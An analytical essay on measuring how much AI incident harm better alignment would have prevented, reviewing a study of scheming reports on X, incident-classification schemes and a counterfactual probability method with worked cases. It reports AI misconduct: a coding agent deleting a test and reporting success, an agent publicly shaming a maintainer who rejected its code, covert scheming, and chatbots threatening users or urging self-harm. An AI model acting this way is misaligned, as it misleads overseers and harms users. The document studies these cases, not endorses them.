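Social media can reveal incidents that do not make the news. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for reports of AI systems scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. It also included "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be misaligned without being covert, or covert without being misaligned.

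To match the search, a post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or a strong reaction such as shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. On 52 test posts, its scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

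The authors kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. These posts had clear evidence, normally a transcript or screenshot, and a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. The authors then removed experiments and merged posts about the same event. They grouped posts with similar wording, combined groups in which the same product did the same thing within 60 days, and checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This left 698 incidents, of which 516 had the minimum score of 5 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and published a blog post shaming the maintainer after he rejected it.

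The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that several behaviours previously documented mainly in experiments also occur in ordinary use, and that reports of them are increasing. They do not claim to have measured how prone models are to scheme, because they don't know how many interactions passed without incident. The increase could be due to more capable models, but also to wider use of agents or to people being more willing to post about them.

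The more severe harms may come from capability failures rather than misalignment. A capability failure could easily explain why Google's Antigravity coding tool misunderstood an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs.

The study is good evidence that such events happen and that the AIID misses most of them. It cannot show what proportion of AI harm comes from misalignment, because it included only incidents with apparent misalignment or concealment. Its scoring guide gives ordinary errors, jailbreaks and user misuse a score of 1, so a voice-cloning fraud would not qualify however much money the victim lost.

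Merging such a collection with a general database can therefore change the result greatly. Suppose that alignment would have prevented 5 percent of the AIID's 1,460 incidents, which is 73. If we add the 698 incidents from X, and assume that none overlap and that alignment would have prevented them all, the share rises to 36 percent solely because we added a source.

### Harms that no incident record captures well

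Some harms involve no specific event that anyone could report. A pupil who lets a chatbot write her essays for three years may never learn to construct an argument, but this doesn't happen on any particular day, and neither she nor her teacher can know how well she would otherwise have written. Someone who spends his evenings talking to an AI companion may slowly lose touch with his friends, or he may have been lonely already. These effects could be widespread. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers regularly used AI companions.

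The AIID counts some harms to society as a whole as incidents. Incident 348, for example, concerns a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, and say such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

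Even harm to individuals can be too private to appear in these records. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's figures with estimates of chatbot use to estimate that, in roughly 4 million American conversations in 2025, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. This number could be well off, because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, but the AIID had twelve entries for such cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend measuring harms like these with surveys and data from the platforms. A share calculated from incident records should not be extended to these harms, because there is no particular reason to think that alignment would prevent the same proportion of them.

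### Drawing the sample

The coder cannot remove these biases but can state exactly which incidents the share refers to, by writing down the population before reading any cases. For example, the population might be every AIID entry with an event date from January 2024 to June 2026, excluding near misses, in a copy of the database downloaded on 1 October 2026. The download date matters because editors keep adding and merging entries on the live site.

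The coder then draws entries at random instead of choosing those that seem instructive. Before using entries that someone has already coded, such as the 214 that had harm codes from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology when Paeth and colleagues wrote, the coder would have to find out how that group was selected. For a share of 20 percent in a random sample of 200 incidents, the 95 percent margin of error is about six percentage points either way. This margin covers only sampling error and doesn't account for harms that never reached the database.

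Duplicates bias a random draw, because an event with three entries is three times as likely to come up as an event with one. Merging all duplicates beforehand would fix this, but it is a lot of work in a database of thousands. An easier way to give every event the same chance of selection is to search for other entries about each event drawn, and keep the event only if the drawn entry is the earliest of them in the population.

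The coder records every exclusion and its reason, such as "duplicate", "story about a trend" or "test that harmed nobody", so that a reader who disagrees can put the incident back and recalculate the share. Incidents that lack detail should stay in the denominator as "unclear". Paeth and colleagues point out that some facts are missing because nobody published them, and others because logs were incomplete or destroyed. If the coder drops these cases, the sample will over-represent incidents that a court or a developer happened to investigate.

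## How existing schemes code the causes of incidents

Several groups have sorted AI incidents by cause, and a coder may be able to reuse some of their work. They designed their schemes for other purposes, such as guiding regulators and engineers, and none records whether a better-aligned model would have prevented the harm. With most of the schemes, a coder can identify misuse fairly well, but misalignment is much harder to find because it usually shares a code with ordinary errors or has no code.

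### Six mechanisms of harm

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes six ways in which AI systems lead to harm. Hoffmann derived them from the more than 200 AIID incidents that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already annotated. Those incidents were not a random sample, so she then tested the mechanisms on a new random sample of 200.

Three of the mechanisms are intentional. In "harm by design", the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose. In "AI misuse", a user does harm with the system against the developer's intentions. In "attacks on AI systems", a cyberattack on the system causes the harm. The other three are unintentional. "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions and bias. "Failure of human oversight" means that a person who should have caught a problem did not. "Integration harm" is a side effect of using a working system in a setting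 that doesn't suit it.

An incident can have more than one mechanism. For example, a testing company used voice recognition software to find people who had taken an English test for UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their list. Hoffmann discusses the case under human oversight, but the software evidently failed too. The AI scribe that recorded a false claim about drug use could likewise get one code for the transcription error and another for the doctor who didn't check the note. Using more than one code partly answers Krueger's complaint that the usual categories leave out the people around the model.

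Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents to AI failure, by far the most common mechanism. Sampling error alone puts the share in the whole database between about 38 and 51 percent. But the figure doesn't separate out the failures that involved misalignment. One of her examples is an algorithm in Arkansas that allotted hours of home care to disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and so miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Another example is chatbots that threatened their users. The Arkansas algorithm, as written, probably couldn't have calculated those hours correctly, whereas a chatbot that can hold a polite conversation could presumably have avoided making threats. Both count as AI failures in this scheme, as does the coding agent that deletes a test and reports success.

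The integration category may also include some misalignment, depending on whose interests the model should serve. Starbucks used a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, and its workers got unstable hours at short notice. Hoffmann calls this integration harm, since the company probably didn't mean to cause hardship. The algorithm was aligned under the developer reading, but under the affected-party reading, a better-aligned one might have produced steadier schedules. Other integration harms have little to do with the model under any reading. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, sent Chicago police out about 70 times a day, and officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls. A better-aligned detector probably wouldn't have given the police more officers to answer those calls.

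### Two kinds of doubt about intent

Hoffmann often could not tell whether a developer or deployer had meant to do harm. Many cases fall between an unforeseeable accident and a deliberate act, as when a company ignores a harm it could easily have foreseen. She treats such cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. This rule matters most on the border between harm by design and integration harm, where the system works and only its owner's intent is in question.

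The rule probably makes incidents look somewhat less intentional than they were. Those caused by the reckless developers Krueger worries about will mostly be coded as unintentional, because outsiders rarely see the internal discussions that would prove otherwise. Among the four causes used here, this moves incidents from misuse to structural causes. It should have little effect on the numbers for misalignment and capability failure, since the system in these incidents did what its owner wanted, whether or not the harm was intentional.

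In 48 of the 200 incidents, the harmful intent was clear, but Hoffmann could not determine whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one that a developer had built for harm. A fake nude image, for example, looks much the same whether it comes from a general image generator or a "nudify" app. She left the 48 cases unresolved and showed them separately from the confirmed ones.

All 48 would normally count as misuse in the sense used here. But whether alignment would have helped under the developer reading depends on the missing fact, since only the general image generator is likely to have a policy against such images. So for about a quarter of the sample, a coder could identify the cause but not whether alignment with the developer would have prevented the harm.

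### Labels from a language model

Hoffmann classified her sample by hand. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a language model has labelled every incident in the AIID, using labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks collected from the literature. A company called Arcola AI built and runs the current version of the tracker.

Three of the labels describe an incident's cause. "Entity" records whether the main cause was a human, an AI or something else. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the outcome occurred before or after deployment. Another label places the incident in one of seven risk domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors, and in a narrower subdomain.

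An early version of the program, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), sent the reports on an incident to Claude Sonnet, which summarised them, identified the harms and assigned the labels. In a separate request, the model rated the severity of each harm without the original reports, because commentary in them had skewed its ratings. The program also stored a short justification for each decision, so readers could check why an incident got its label. Mylius called the tool a proof of concept and acknowledged that it misclassified some incidents.

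According to MIT, about half of all incidents are now intentional. The largest risk domain is malicious actors, and most of the incidents in it are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The second largest domain is AI system safety, failures and limitations. Only 2 percent of incidents occurred before deployment.

An outcome counts as "intentional" here if it was expected from pursuing a goal, and the definition doesn't specify whose goal. If a shop installs face recognition knowing that it will record every customer, the recording could count as intentional even if the shop wishes no one ill.

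The definition also makes it unreliable to identify misalignment by combining the labels "AI" for entity and "intentional" for intent. A deepfake video would get both labels if the classifier named the generator as the entity and took the intent from the person who ordered the video. The website of the AI Incident Database shows MIT labels for 988 incidents. The intent is "intentional" in 416 of them, while the entity is "human" in only 281 and "other" in 8, so at least 127 incidents must combine "AI" with "intentional". It is unlikely that all of these involved a model acting against instructions.

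### Eight incidents at most

The MIT scheme covers misalignment in subdomain 7.1, which is for AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or values, especially those of designers or users. The subdomain's definition mentions reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The AIID's website doesn't show a count for this subdomain, but its other figures are enough to calculate an upper limit.

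Of the 261 incidents in the system-safety domain, 253 are in subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. If each incident has only one subdomain, the other eight fall under misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency or AI welfare, so the classifier coded fewer than 1 percent of the 988 incidents as misaligned goals, and perhaps none.

One figure can be subtracted from the other because both come from the same automatic classification of the same incidents. But the classification is old. The AI Incident Database probably reached 988 incidents in the spring of 2025, since Hoffmann reported more than 1,200 in October 2025, of which 279 were new that year. It still displayed the same counts in 2026, when it had well over a thousand incidents. The ceiling of eight therefore predates the agent incidents of 2026 and most of the posts about scheming that researchers later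 collected from X.

The number is also low because several domains classify incidents by the kind of harm rather than its cause. Discrimination and toxicity (219 incidents), misinformation (109), and privacy and security (76) together make up 41 percent of the total. If a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, the classifier can reasonably choose "exposure to toxic content", whose definition includes harmful advice. The incident is then not counted in the system-safety domain, whatever caused the chatbot's response. The two subdomains for toxic content and unequal performance contain at most 104 incidents, some of which may involve a model that could have behaved better.

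Even within the system-safety domain, the boundary between 7.1 and 7.3 is unclear. The definition of 7.3 includes systems that fail to perform reliably in areas that require moral reasoning. A model that identifies what its user wants but does something worse could fall under either, and press reports usually describe only the bad result. The eight incidents therefore don't limit how often models were misaligned, because they show only how often the classifier used one label.

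Structural causes hardly appear either. The two smallest domains, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm, together account for 40 of the 988 incidents. These domains include overreliance, competition between developers and failures of governance.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the MIT labels and Hoffmann's codes may come from how each scheme defines its categories. Her AI failure category includes bias and false output, which MIT puts in other domains. Adding MIT's subdomains for lack of capability, unfair discrimination and false information gives 473 incidents, or 48 percent, not far from her 44.5 percent. The match is rough, because some of the discrimination was presumably deliberate.

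### Known and potential causes

Both schemes give a guess and a well-documented fact the same code. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) instead ask annotators to mark every label as "known" or "potential". "Known" means nearly certain, and "potential" means that the label is more likely than not to be relevant, or close to that.

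The GMF scheme has three lists: the goals of the system, its methods and technologies, and the technical causes of its failure. A goal might be "translation" and a method "transformer neural network". A failure cause might be "concept drift", which means that the world has changed since the system was trained. PhD-level experts in machine learning or AI safety applied the first version to 41 incidents.

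The annotators start with what they can observe and then infer the rest. For the medical scribe, they would first record the goal, transcription, which any news story would mention. They would then look up the methods used in earlier transcription incidents and combine these with their own expertise to infer the scribe's likely method. Finally, they would use the goal, the method and the earlier incidents to infer what went wrong. They link each label to a passage in the reports and add a comment explaining their reasoning.

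This is a sensible way to handle limited evidence, but it favours familiar causes. If the first few annotators attribute transcription errors to background noise, later ones will see that in the earlier records and be more inclined to choose it again. They are less likely to identify a new kind of failure, such as an agent that conceals its mistakes, because it appears in few earlier records.

The early results also show that outsiders know little about these incidents. Pittaras and McGregor report that 49 percent of the labels were known and 51 percent potential. Each incident had on average 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. Nearly all the goals were known, and if all of them were, only about 39 percent of the labels for methods and causes were known. Because incidents had almost four causes on average, a count of causes can't be read as a share of incidents.

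GMF could record misalignment, because annotators may add new labels. An annotator could mark the deleted test as "known" misalignment if the log showed that the agent understood the instruction, and as "potential" if the programmer's complaint was the only remaining evidence. The scheme is less suited to recording the roles of the fraudster or the careless hospital, because it covers technical causes, though Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. A coder working on the alignment question could use the "known" and "potential" grades without the rest of the scheme.

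### A written rule for misuse

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies the MIT subdomains to a much larger collection of incidents to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. It merges the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident according to a written codebook, and a smaller model recoded a tenth of them as a check.

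The codebook's "who drove it" rule separates misuse from failure. An incident belongs to domain 4 (malicious actors and misuse) if a person deliberately used AI to do harm, and to domain 3 or 7 if the system failed or misbehaved on its own. A fabricated video that someone uses to do harm is therefore coded as misuse, while a chatbot's false answer is coded as misinformation.

By this rule, 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43 percent, are in domain 4, and 13 percent are in the system-safety domain. The shares in the AIID's older figures are 29 and 26 percent. The collections differ in their sources and years, and the coders had different instructions, so one can't attribute the gap to any single change.

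The 43 percent isn't an exact count of misuse, because domain 4 will leave out some cases. In one incident, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. Allmendinger and colleagues code this as a security vulnerability, in domain 2, although the hackers clearly had a harmful purpose. A fake political video goes in domain 4 if a campaign, a state or a named group made or spread it, but under misinformation if it is a single fake and nobody knows who made it.

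A separate field in the codebook records whether the harm arose within the system's intended purpose or from misuse, or whether this is unclear. Following the European Union's AI Act, it defines the intended purpose as what the provider presents the system as being for. The field can therefore differ from the risk domain. A man who makes sexual images of his neighbour with a nudify app is using the app for its evident purpose, so the field should be coded "within purpose", while the risk domain is malicious actors. Coders can rely mainly on the risk domain for the user reading, but the developer reading requires something closer to the separate field, which records whether the provider meant the system for that use.

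Even then, they would often not know which provider to ask about. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 domain 4 incidents. The same missing information left 48 of Hoffmann's cases unresolved.

The mix of causes also changes in any sample that requires a named company. When Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents they could match to American securities filings, the share in domain 4, which covers misuse, fell from 43 to 8 percent, and the system-safety share rose from 13 to 30 percent. A coder who started from the matched incidents would conclude that misuse was a minor problem.

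### Where misaligned agents go in the codebook

The codebook defines subdomain 7.1 more narrowly than MIT does, limiting it to systems that act against their operators' or users' intent in pursuit of an objective. This definition is close to misalignment under the user reading, and it would cover the agent that deletes the test.

But the same agent could get a different code under another rule, which puts wrong information under misinformation and a wrong action under 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. One of the rule's examples of a wrong action is "an agent deleting files". An agent may delete files because it misunderstood a command or because it was pursuing something the user did not want, and the rules for close calls don't distinguish between these causes. The coding model will probably choose 7.3 in most such cases, since the codebook lists file deletion as an example there.

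The evidence requirement has a similar effect. Every label needs a word-for-word quotation from the incident record or a linked article, and the coding model must not fill gaps from general knowledge. This makes the labels easy to check and prevents the speculation that GMF allows. However, journalists can usually report what an agent did but seldom what goal it was pursuing, so there will often be a quotation to support 7.3 and none to support 7.1.

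Chatbot incidents raise the same problem as the MIT labels. In November 2024, a student asked Google's Gemini about the difficulties ageing adults face, and it told him that he was a burden on society and should die. Allmendinger and colleagues code this as exposure to toxic content. The label is accurate, but we can't tell from it whether Gemini was able to answer properly. The student, Google and presumably everyone else wanted an ordinary answer, so the incident is a good candidate for misalignment under all three readings.

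The codebook handles structural causes somewhat better. It adds a subdomain for harm from interactions between several AI agents, which would suit the flash crash. It also records whether the harm first arose in the system's own behaviour, in people's use of it, or in wider systems such as labour markets. The last category is close to a structural cause, although it describes where the harm arose more than why.

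### From 8 in 92 to about half

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed all 92 incidents then in the AIID and found some degree of malicious intent in eight, or 9 percent. They concluded that most AI incidents happen by accident.

Only six of the eight involved a malicious person. In three, social media users or creators manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, one that fooled a biometric check and one that stole cryptocurrency. One was a fake video and audio recording of a public official.

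In the other two cases, Williams and Yampolskiy regarded the AI itself as the malicious agent. In one, bots that edited Wikipedia kept undoing each other's changes because their creators wanted different things. Each bot seems to have done what its owner wished, so the cause looks structural. In the other, computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. If the designers had not wanted this, and the opponents could have played without exploiting it, it was misalignment. The code for malicious intent therefore grouped a structural conflict and a possible case of misalignment with hacking and hate speech.

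Today's figure of about half is not directly comparable with 9 percent. Williams and Yampolskiy counted malice, while the MIT label covers any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Some of the 84 incidents they considered free of malice would probably be intentional under the MIT definition, so part of the rise comes from the difference in definitions.

According to MIT, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that the classifier attributed to humans. The classifier used the same definitions throughout, so a change in definitions can't explain the trend. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation grew, while the share involving lack of capability or robustness shrank.

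The most likely reason is the spread of generative AI. Systems that make images, voices or videos have become much more common in the record since 2022 and now account for around half of all incidents. The most common purpose of any recorded system is to generate deepfake videos. In 2021, a typical entry might have been a car that braked for no reason or a face recogniser that confused two people. A cheap voice generator is far more useful to a fraudster than either of those systems.

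*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) supports this explanation. It analyses 499 publicly reported incidents and traces most of them to use-related causes, with harm that reached people other than the users. Use-related causes are broader than misuse, though, and could include a lawyer trusting an invented citation.

Capability failures may not have become less frequent, because their share would fall even if their number stayed constant while reports of fraud grew. Either way, users wanted the harm in a much larger share of incidents from 2025 than from 2021, so how one reads the alignment question will affect a recent sample much more than an older one.

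### Matching the schemes to the four causes

A coder can use these schemes to find incidents worth reading, but can't translate the schemes' codes directly into the four causes. The incidents in Domain 4 are a reasonable first list of misuse cases. To find misalignment, the coder has to reread the incidents under AI failure, lack of capability, toxic content and false information, and judge whether each system could have done what its principal wanted.

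In the table, "no match" means the scheme has no code for the cause. "Mixed" means the nearest code also includes incidents with a different cause, so its count can't be used as the number of incidents with the cause in question.

| Scheme and who applies it | Misuse | Misalignment | Capability failure | Structural cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann: one researcher | AI misuse, attacks and most harm by design | No match; most cases fall under AI failure | Mixed: AI failure also includes misalignment | Mixed: integration harm and failure of human oversight |
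| MIT tracker: a language model | Domain 4, malicious actors; "intentional" is too broad | Subdomain 7.1, but other cases fall under 7.3, toxic content or false information | Mixed: subdomain 7.3, with some errors in domains 1 and 3 | Mixed: domain 6 and parts of domain 5 |
| Pittaras and McGregor: expert annotators | No match; covers technical causes only | No fixed code, but annotators can add one as known or potential | Technical failure causes, such as concept drift | No match; covers technical causes only |
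| Allmendinger and colleagues: a language model with a codebook | Domain 4, plus a separate field for use outside the provider's purpose | Subdomain 7.1, but agents that delete files go to 7.3 | Mixed: subdomain 7.3, with false answers under 3.1 | Mixed: domain 6, multi-agent risks and harm in wider systems |
| Williams and Yampolskiy: the two authors | Mixed: six of the eight incidents with malicious intent | No match; one possible case counted as malicious intent | No match; part of the remaining 84 incidents | No match; one case counted as malicious intent |

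## Testing a single incident step by step

The existing codes rarely separate misalignment from ordinary error, so a coder who wants to know whether better alignment would have helped has to work through each incident individually. Six questions are enough for most cases:

1. What did the system do, and who wanted what?
2. Was the output what the person instructing the system wanted?
3. Would a more capable model with the same aims have averted the harm?
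4. Would an equally capable model with different aims have averted it?
5. Would the harm have come about by another route?
6. What else would have been enough to prevent it?

The answer to the first question should contain only facts. In the AI scribe case, the program wrote a sentence about psychedelic mushrooms, and the urologist, the patient and presumably the vendor all wanted an accurate note. The coder should record what people wanted at the time, because a company may disown its product's behaviour only after a newspaper reports it.

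If the output was what the instructing person wanted, the cause is usually misuse or structural, and better alignment with the user would have changed little. If it was not, the coder asks whether more skill or different aims would have averted the harm. If only more skill would have, the incident is a capability failure. If only different aims would have, the model was misaligned with the principal the coder has in mind. Sometimes either would have worked, as when an AI scribe could have heard better or could have marked the passage as unclear. If neither would have worked, the cause is probably the people and institutions around the model.

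The coder asks the question about different aims three times, once for each reading of alignment (user, developer and affected party). The last two questions are whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether a quick human check might have prevented the incident just as well. Asking them helps the coder avoid giving alignment too much credit.

### From answers to a probability

The coder should finish with a probability, because a yes or no discards the coder's uncertainty. Suppose ten incidents each have a 30 percent chance of having been preventable through better alignment. On average, three of them would have been preventable, but a coder who had to answer yes or no would answer no for all ten.

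It helps to split the estimate into parts:

P(averted) = P(the aligned model acts differently) × P(this stops the harm) × P(the harm finds no other route)

Each part assumes that the ones before it hold. If an aligned scribe had a 50 percent chance of flagging the false sentence, the doctor had a 60 percent chance of acting on the flag, and the claim had no other way into the record, then alignment had a 30 percent chance of preventing the incident. Someone who disagrees with that estimate can say which part is wrong.

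The result is a version of the but-for test, and *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), sets out the mathematics behind it. The paper uses a quantity called the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y would have been false if X had been false | X and Y were both true)

Here Y is the harm and X is the suspected cause, which for the alignment question is the model's lack of alignment under the chosen reading. A PN of 0 means the harm would have happened without X, and a PN of 1 means it would not have.

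Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why outcome statistics can't determine this number. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom die, so 80 percent survive. The second cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it. But of every 20 people who die after the second, 10 would have lived without it, assuming the fatal reaction is equally common among patients who would and wouldn't have recovered untreated. PN is therefore 0 for a death after the first treatment and one half for a death after the second, although the survival rates are identical. Similarly, a coder who knows how often a chatbot's users come to harm still needs an account of how one particular user's harm came about to judge whether it depended on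 the chatbot.

Alignment might have reduced a harm without removing it. Richens and colleagues deal with this by comparing how well off the person was with how well off she would have been:

harm = sum over possible outcomes y* of P(y* | the facts) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, y is what happened, and each y* is something that might have happened instead. In the invented fraud, an accountant transfers $200,000. Suppose that if the voice generator had refused, there would have been a 10 percent chance of no loss, a 20 percent chance that the fraudster got $50,000 with a poorer imitation, and a 70 percent chance of the same loss. The expected saving is 0.1 × $200,000 + 0.2 × $150,000 = $50,000, which is a quarter of the loss, although the chance of preventing all of it is only 10 percent.

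The "max" in the formula excludes outcomes in which the person would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues count those separately, as benefits of what actually happened. A coder should likewise note if an aligned model might have made things worse, for example by refusing to answer someone who needed help.

### Where the but-for test fails

In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him of them a moment later. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so by the but-for test Alice did him no harm, which is hard to believe. This problem is called preemption. Richens and colleagues solve it by blocking the path from Alice's choice to Eve's. They imagine that Alice leaves Bob alone and that Eve still does nothing, as she did in reality. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's robbery harmed him.

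A coder needs both calculations. When deciding whether a model caused a harm, the coder can reasonably assume that Eve would not have stolen the clubs, because the existence of other thieves doesn't excuse the one who took them. When estimating how much harm alignment would have averted, the coder has to account for the theft Eve would have committed, because Bob would still have lost his clubs. Much the same applies to a fraudster who can choose among several voice generators. The one he used helped to cause the loss, but if it had refused, he would probably have tried another.

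Golf clubs also illustrate the problem of omissions. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs. He would have been happier with them, but we wouldn't normally say that she harmed him. If she worked in a golf shop and he had already paid for them, we would. Richens and colleagues conclude that we have to choose a default action for comparison, and that the definition of harm doesn't determine which one. For AI incidents, the default depends on how we read "better alignment". A chatbot that doesn't warn its user has made things worse only compared with one that would have warned him, and the three readings differ on when a chatbot should give a warning.

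An incident is overdetermined when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough to produce it. For example, a landlord might use two screening programs and turn down any applicant whom either one rejects. If both wrongly reject the same woman, correcting only one would not get her the flat, so the but-for test implies that neither program caused the rejection. The coder should therefore also test the two programs together, and report both that aligning one alone would not have prevented the rejection and that aligning both might have.

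One proposed repair counts something as a cause if the harm depends on it when certain other facts are held fixed. Richens and colleagues object with the case of an officer who sees a soldier drowning. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. A coder who used this rule to estimate prevention would conclude that better alignment would have saved people it could not have saved.

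Joint causes are probably the most common difficulty in incident records. According to the AI Incident Database's *Flock Safety* page, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped a motorist at gunpoint in 2024 because a licence-plate reader had wrongly matched his truck to a stolen plate (incident 1717). A police dog bit him, and the department later reprimanded an officer for not verifying the plate. Either a correct reading or a check of the plate by the officers would have prevented this, so the but-for test gives full credit to each. The shares of harm preventable by different remedies can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. If alignment would have prevented 30 percent of harm, other measures could still have prevented more than 70 percent.

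### Six cases

The percentages below are rough judgements, and another coder could reasonably choose different ones.

Voice&Data reports that a woman in Florida lost $15,000 after scammers used a clone of her daughter's voice to ask for money. The scammers got the output they wanted, so the answer under the user reading is 0.

The article doesn't name the generator, so the coder has to guess whether its developer had a rule against cloning a voice without consent. The coder might put the chance of that at 70 percent, and the chance that the generator could have recognised the fraud at 50 percent, since a daughter begging for money is more suspicious than an overdue invoice. The scammers would probably have switched to another tool, or had someone impersonate the daughter on a bad line, so there is perhaps a 20 percent chance that a refusal would have prevented the fraud. Under the developer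 reading, the chance that better alignment would have prevented it is the product of all three estimates, or 7 percent. Under the affected-party reading, the developer's policy doesn't matter, so the chance is 10 percent.

Both figures are low because the scammers could probably have found another route. If every voice generator had been aligned with the people it affects, the chance that the scammers would have found no other route might have been 60 percent instead of 20, which would raise the answer to 30 percent. This is a different counterfactual, and the coder should report it separately. Under either counterfactual, the mother could also have avoided the loss by calling her daughter back.

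In incident 1697, an officer in Costa Mesa, California, tracked a woman he was seeing. He pleaded guilty to misdemeanours that included unauthorised computer access, according to New Santa Ana (2026). Prosecutors said he had used the department's Flock plate reader to follow the woman and her romantic interests.

The system gave the officer what he asked for, so the user reading again gives 0. The other readings score little higher. The AI in a plate reader turns photographs into plate numbers, and different aims would not give it any information about why an officer wants to find a car. The officer also had access to a separate police database, where prosecutors accuse him of making 13 inquiries unrelated to his job, including searches for the woman, someone she had dated and his own wife. *Bell Police Officer Charged With Illegally Accessing DMV Information* (Los Angeles County District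 Attorney's Office, 2026) announces charges against another Californian officer, who apparently did not use a plate reader. He is accused of looking up motor vehicle records and putting a GPS tracker on his ex-girlfriend's car.

Other measures would have done more. The department put the Costa Mesa officer on leave in December 2023, but he could still search the plate reader in June 2024, when he used it to find the address of the woman's new boyfriend. (Voice of OC's *Will Costa Mesa Ditch License Plate Surveillance Cameras After Cop Stalking Scandal* (2026) says he no longer had his job by then.) Closing his account would have stopped the June search, but not the ones he made on duty in 2023.

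Flock has since announced privacy guardrails and auditing controls, according to the OECD's *Flock AI License Plate Readers Misused by Police, Prompting Privacy Reforms* (2026). Audits should catch the heaviest users, such as a Florida officer who allegedly ran 717 searches on his estranged wife's car (incident 1761), but only if someone reads them. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer whose searches came to light only after his victims looked up their own plates on a website that collects audit data. The institute, which represents residents suing over such systems, wants police to need a warrant. A warrant requirement would probably have stopped most of these searches, since no judge would knowingly approve one.

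When police arrest the wrong man after a false face match, the three readings give the same answer, because the police, the vendor and the man all wanted the system to find the right person. A more accurate system would very probably have prevented the arrest.

An equally accurate recogniser could have helped only if it had presented the match as weak and the police had taken notice. Incidents with plate readers, such as the Toledo case, suggest that they might not have. In another, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 245*, a reader in San Francisco mistook a car's plate for that of a stolen vehicle of a different make. Police did not check the photograph by eye, partly because its quality was poor, and they held an innocent person at gunpoint. If there was a 30 percent chance that the recogniser had a usable sign of doubt, and a 30 percent chance that the police would have heeded it, the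 chance that it would have helped is about 10 percent.

In *Incident 111* of the AI Incident Database, Amazon dismissed contract delivery drivers from Amazon Flex through automated evaluations with little human involvement. Drivers said they had lost their work over things like locked gates and bad weather. The automatic MIT classification lists AI as the main cause and labels the outcome "intentional".

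Amazon both developed the system and gave it its instructions, so the user and developer readings are the same. Amazon presumably did not want to dismiss good drivers. But a former manager says the company knew the software would make mistakes and considered fixing them an unnecessary expense while drivers were easy to replace, according to a summary of Bloomberg's 2021 investigation that the Italian computer scientist Enrico Nardelli circulated. If so, the system largely did what Amazon wanted, and the cause is structural. A system better aligned with Amazon might have made somewhat better use of the data it already had, which justifies perhaps 10 percent.

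Under the affected-party reading, the system would also have considered the drivers' livelihoods, and might have declined to dismiss someone on doubtful evidence. Suppose this would have spared 60 percent of the drivers who had done nothing wrong, but Amazon would have overruled the system in a third of those cases to save money. The answer is then 40 percent. Because the entry covers many drivers, this figure is better read as the share of wrongful dismissals prevented than as the chance of preventing all of them. A proper appeal to a human manager could have saved many of the same jobs.

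In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

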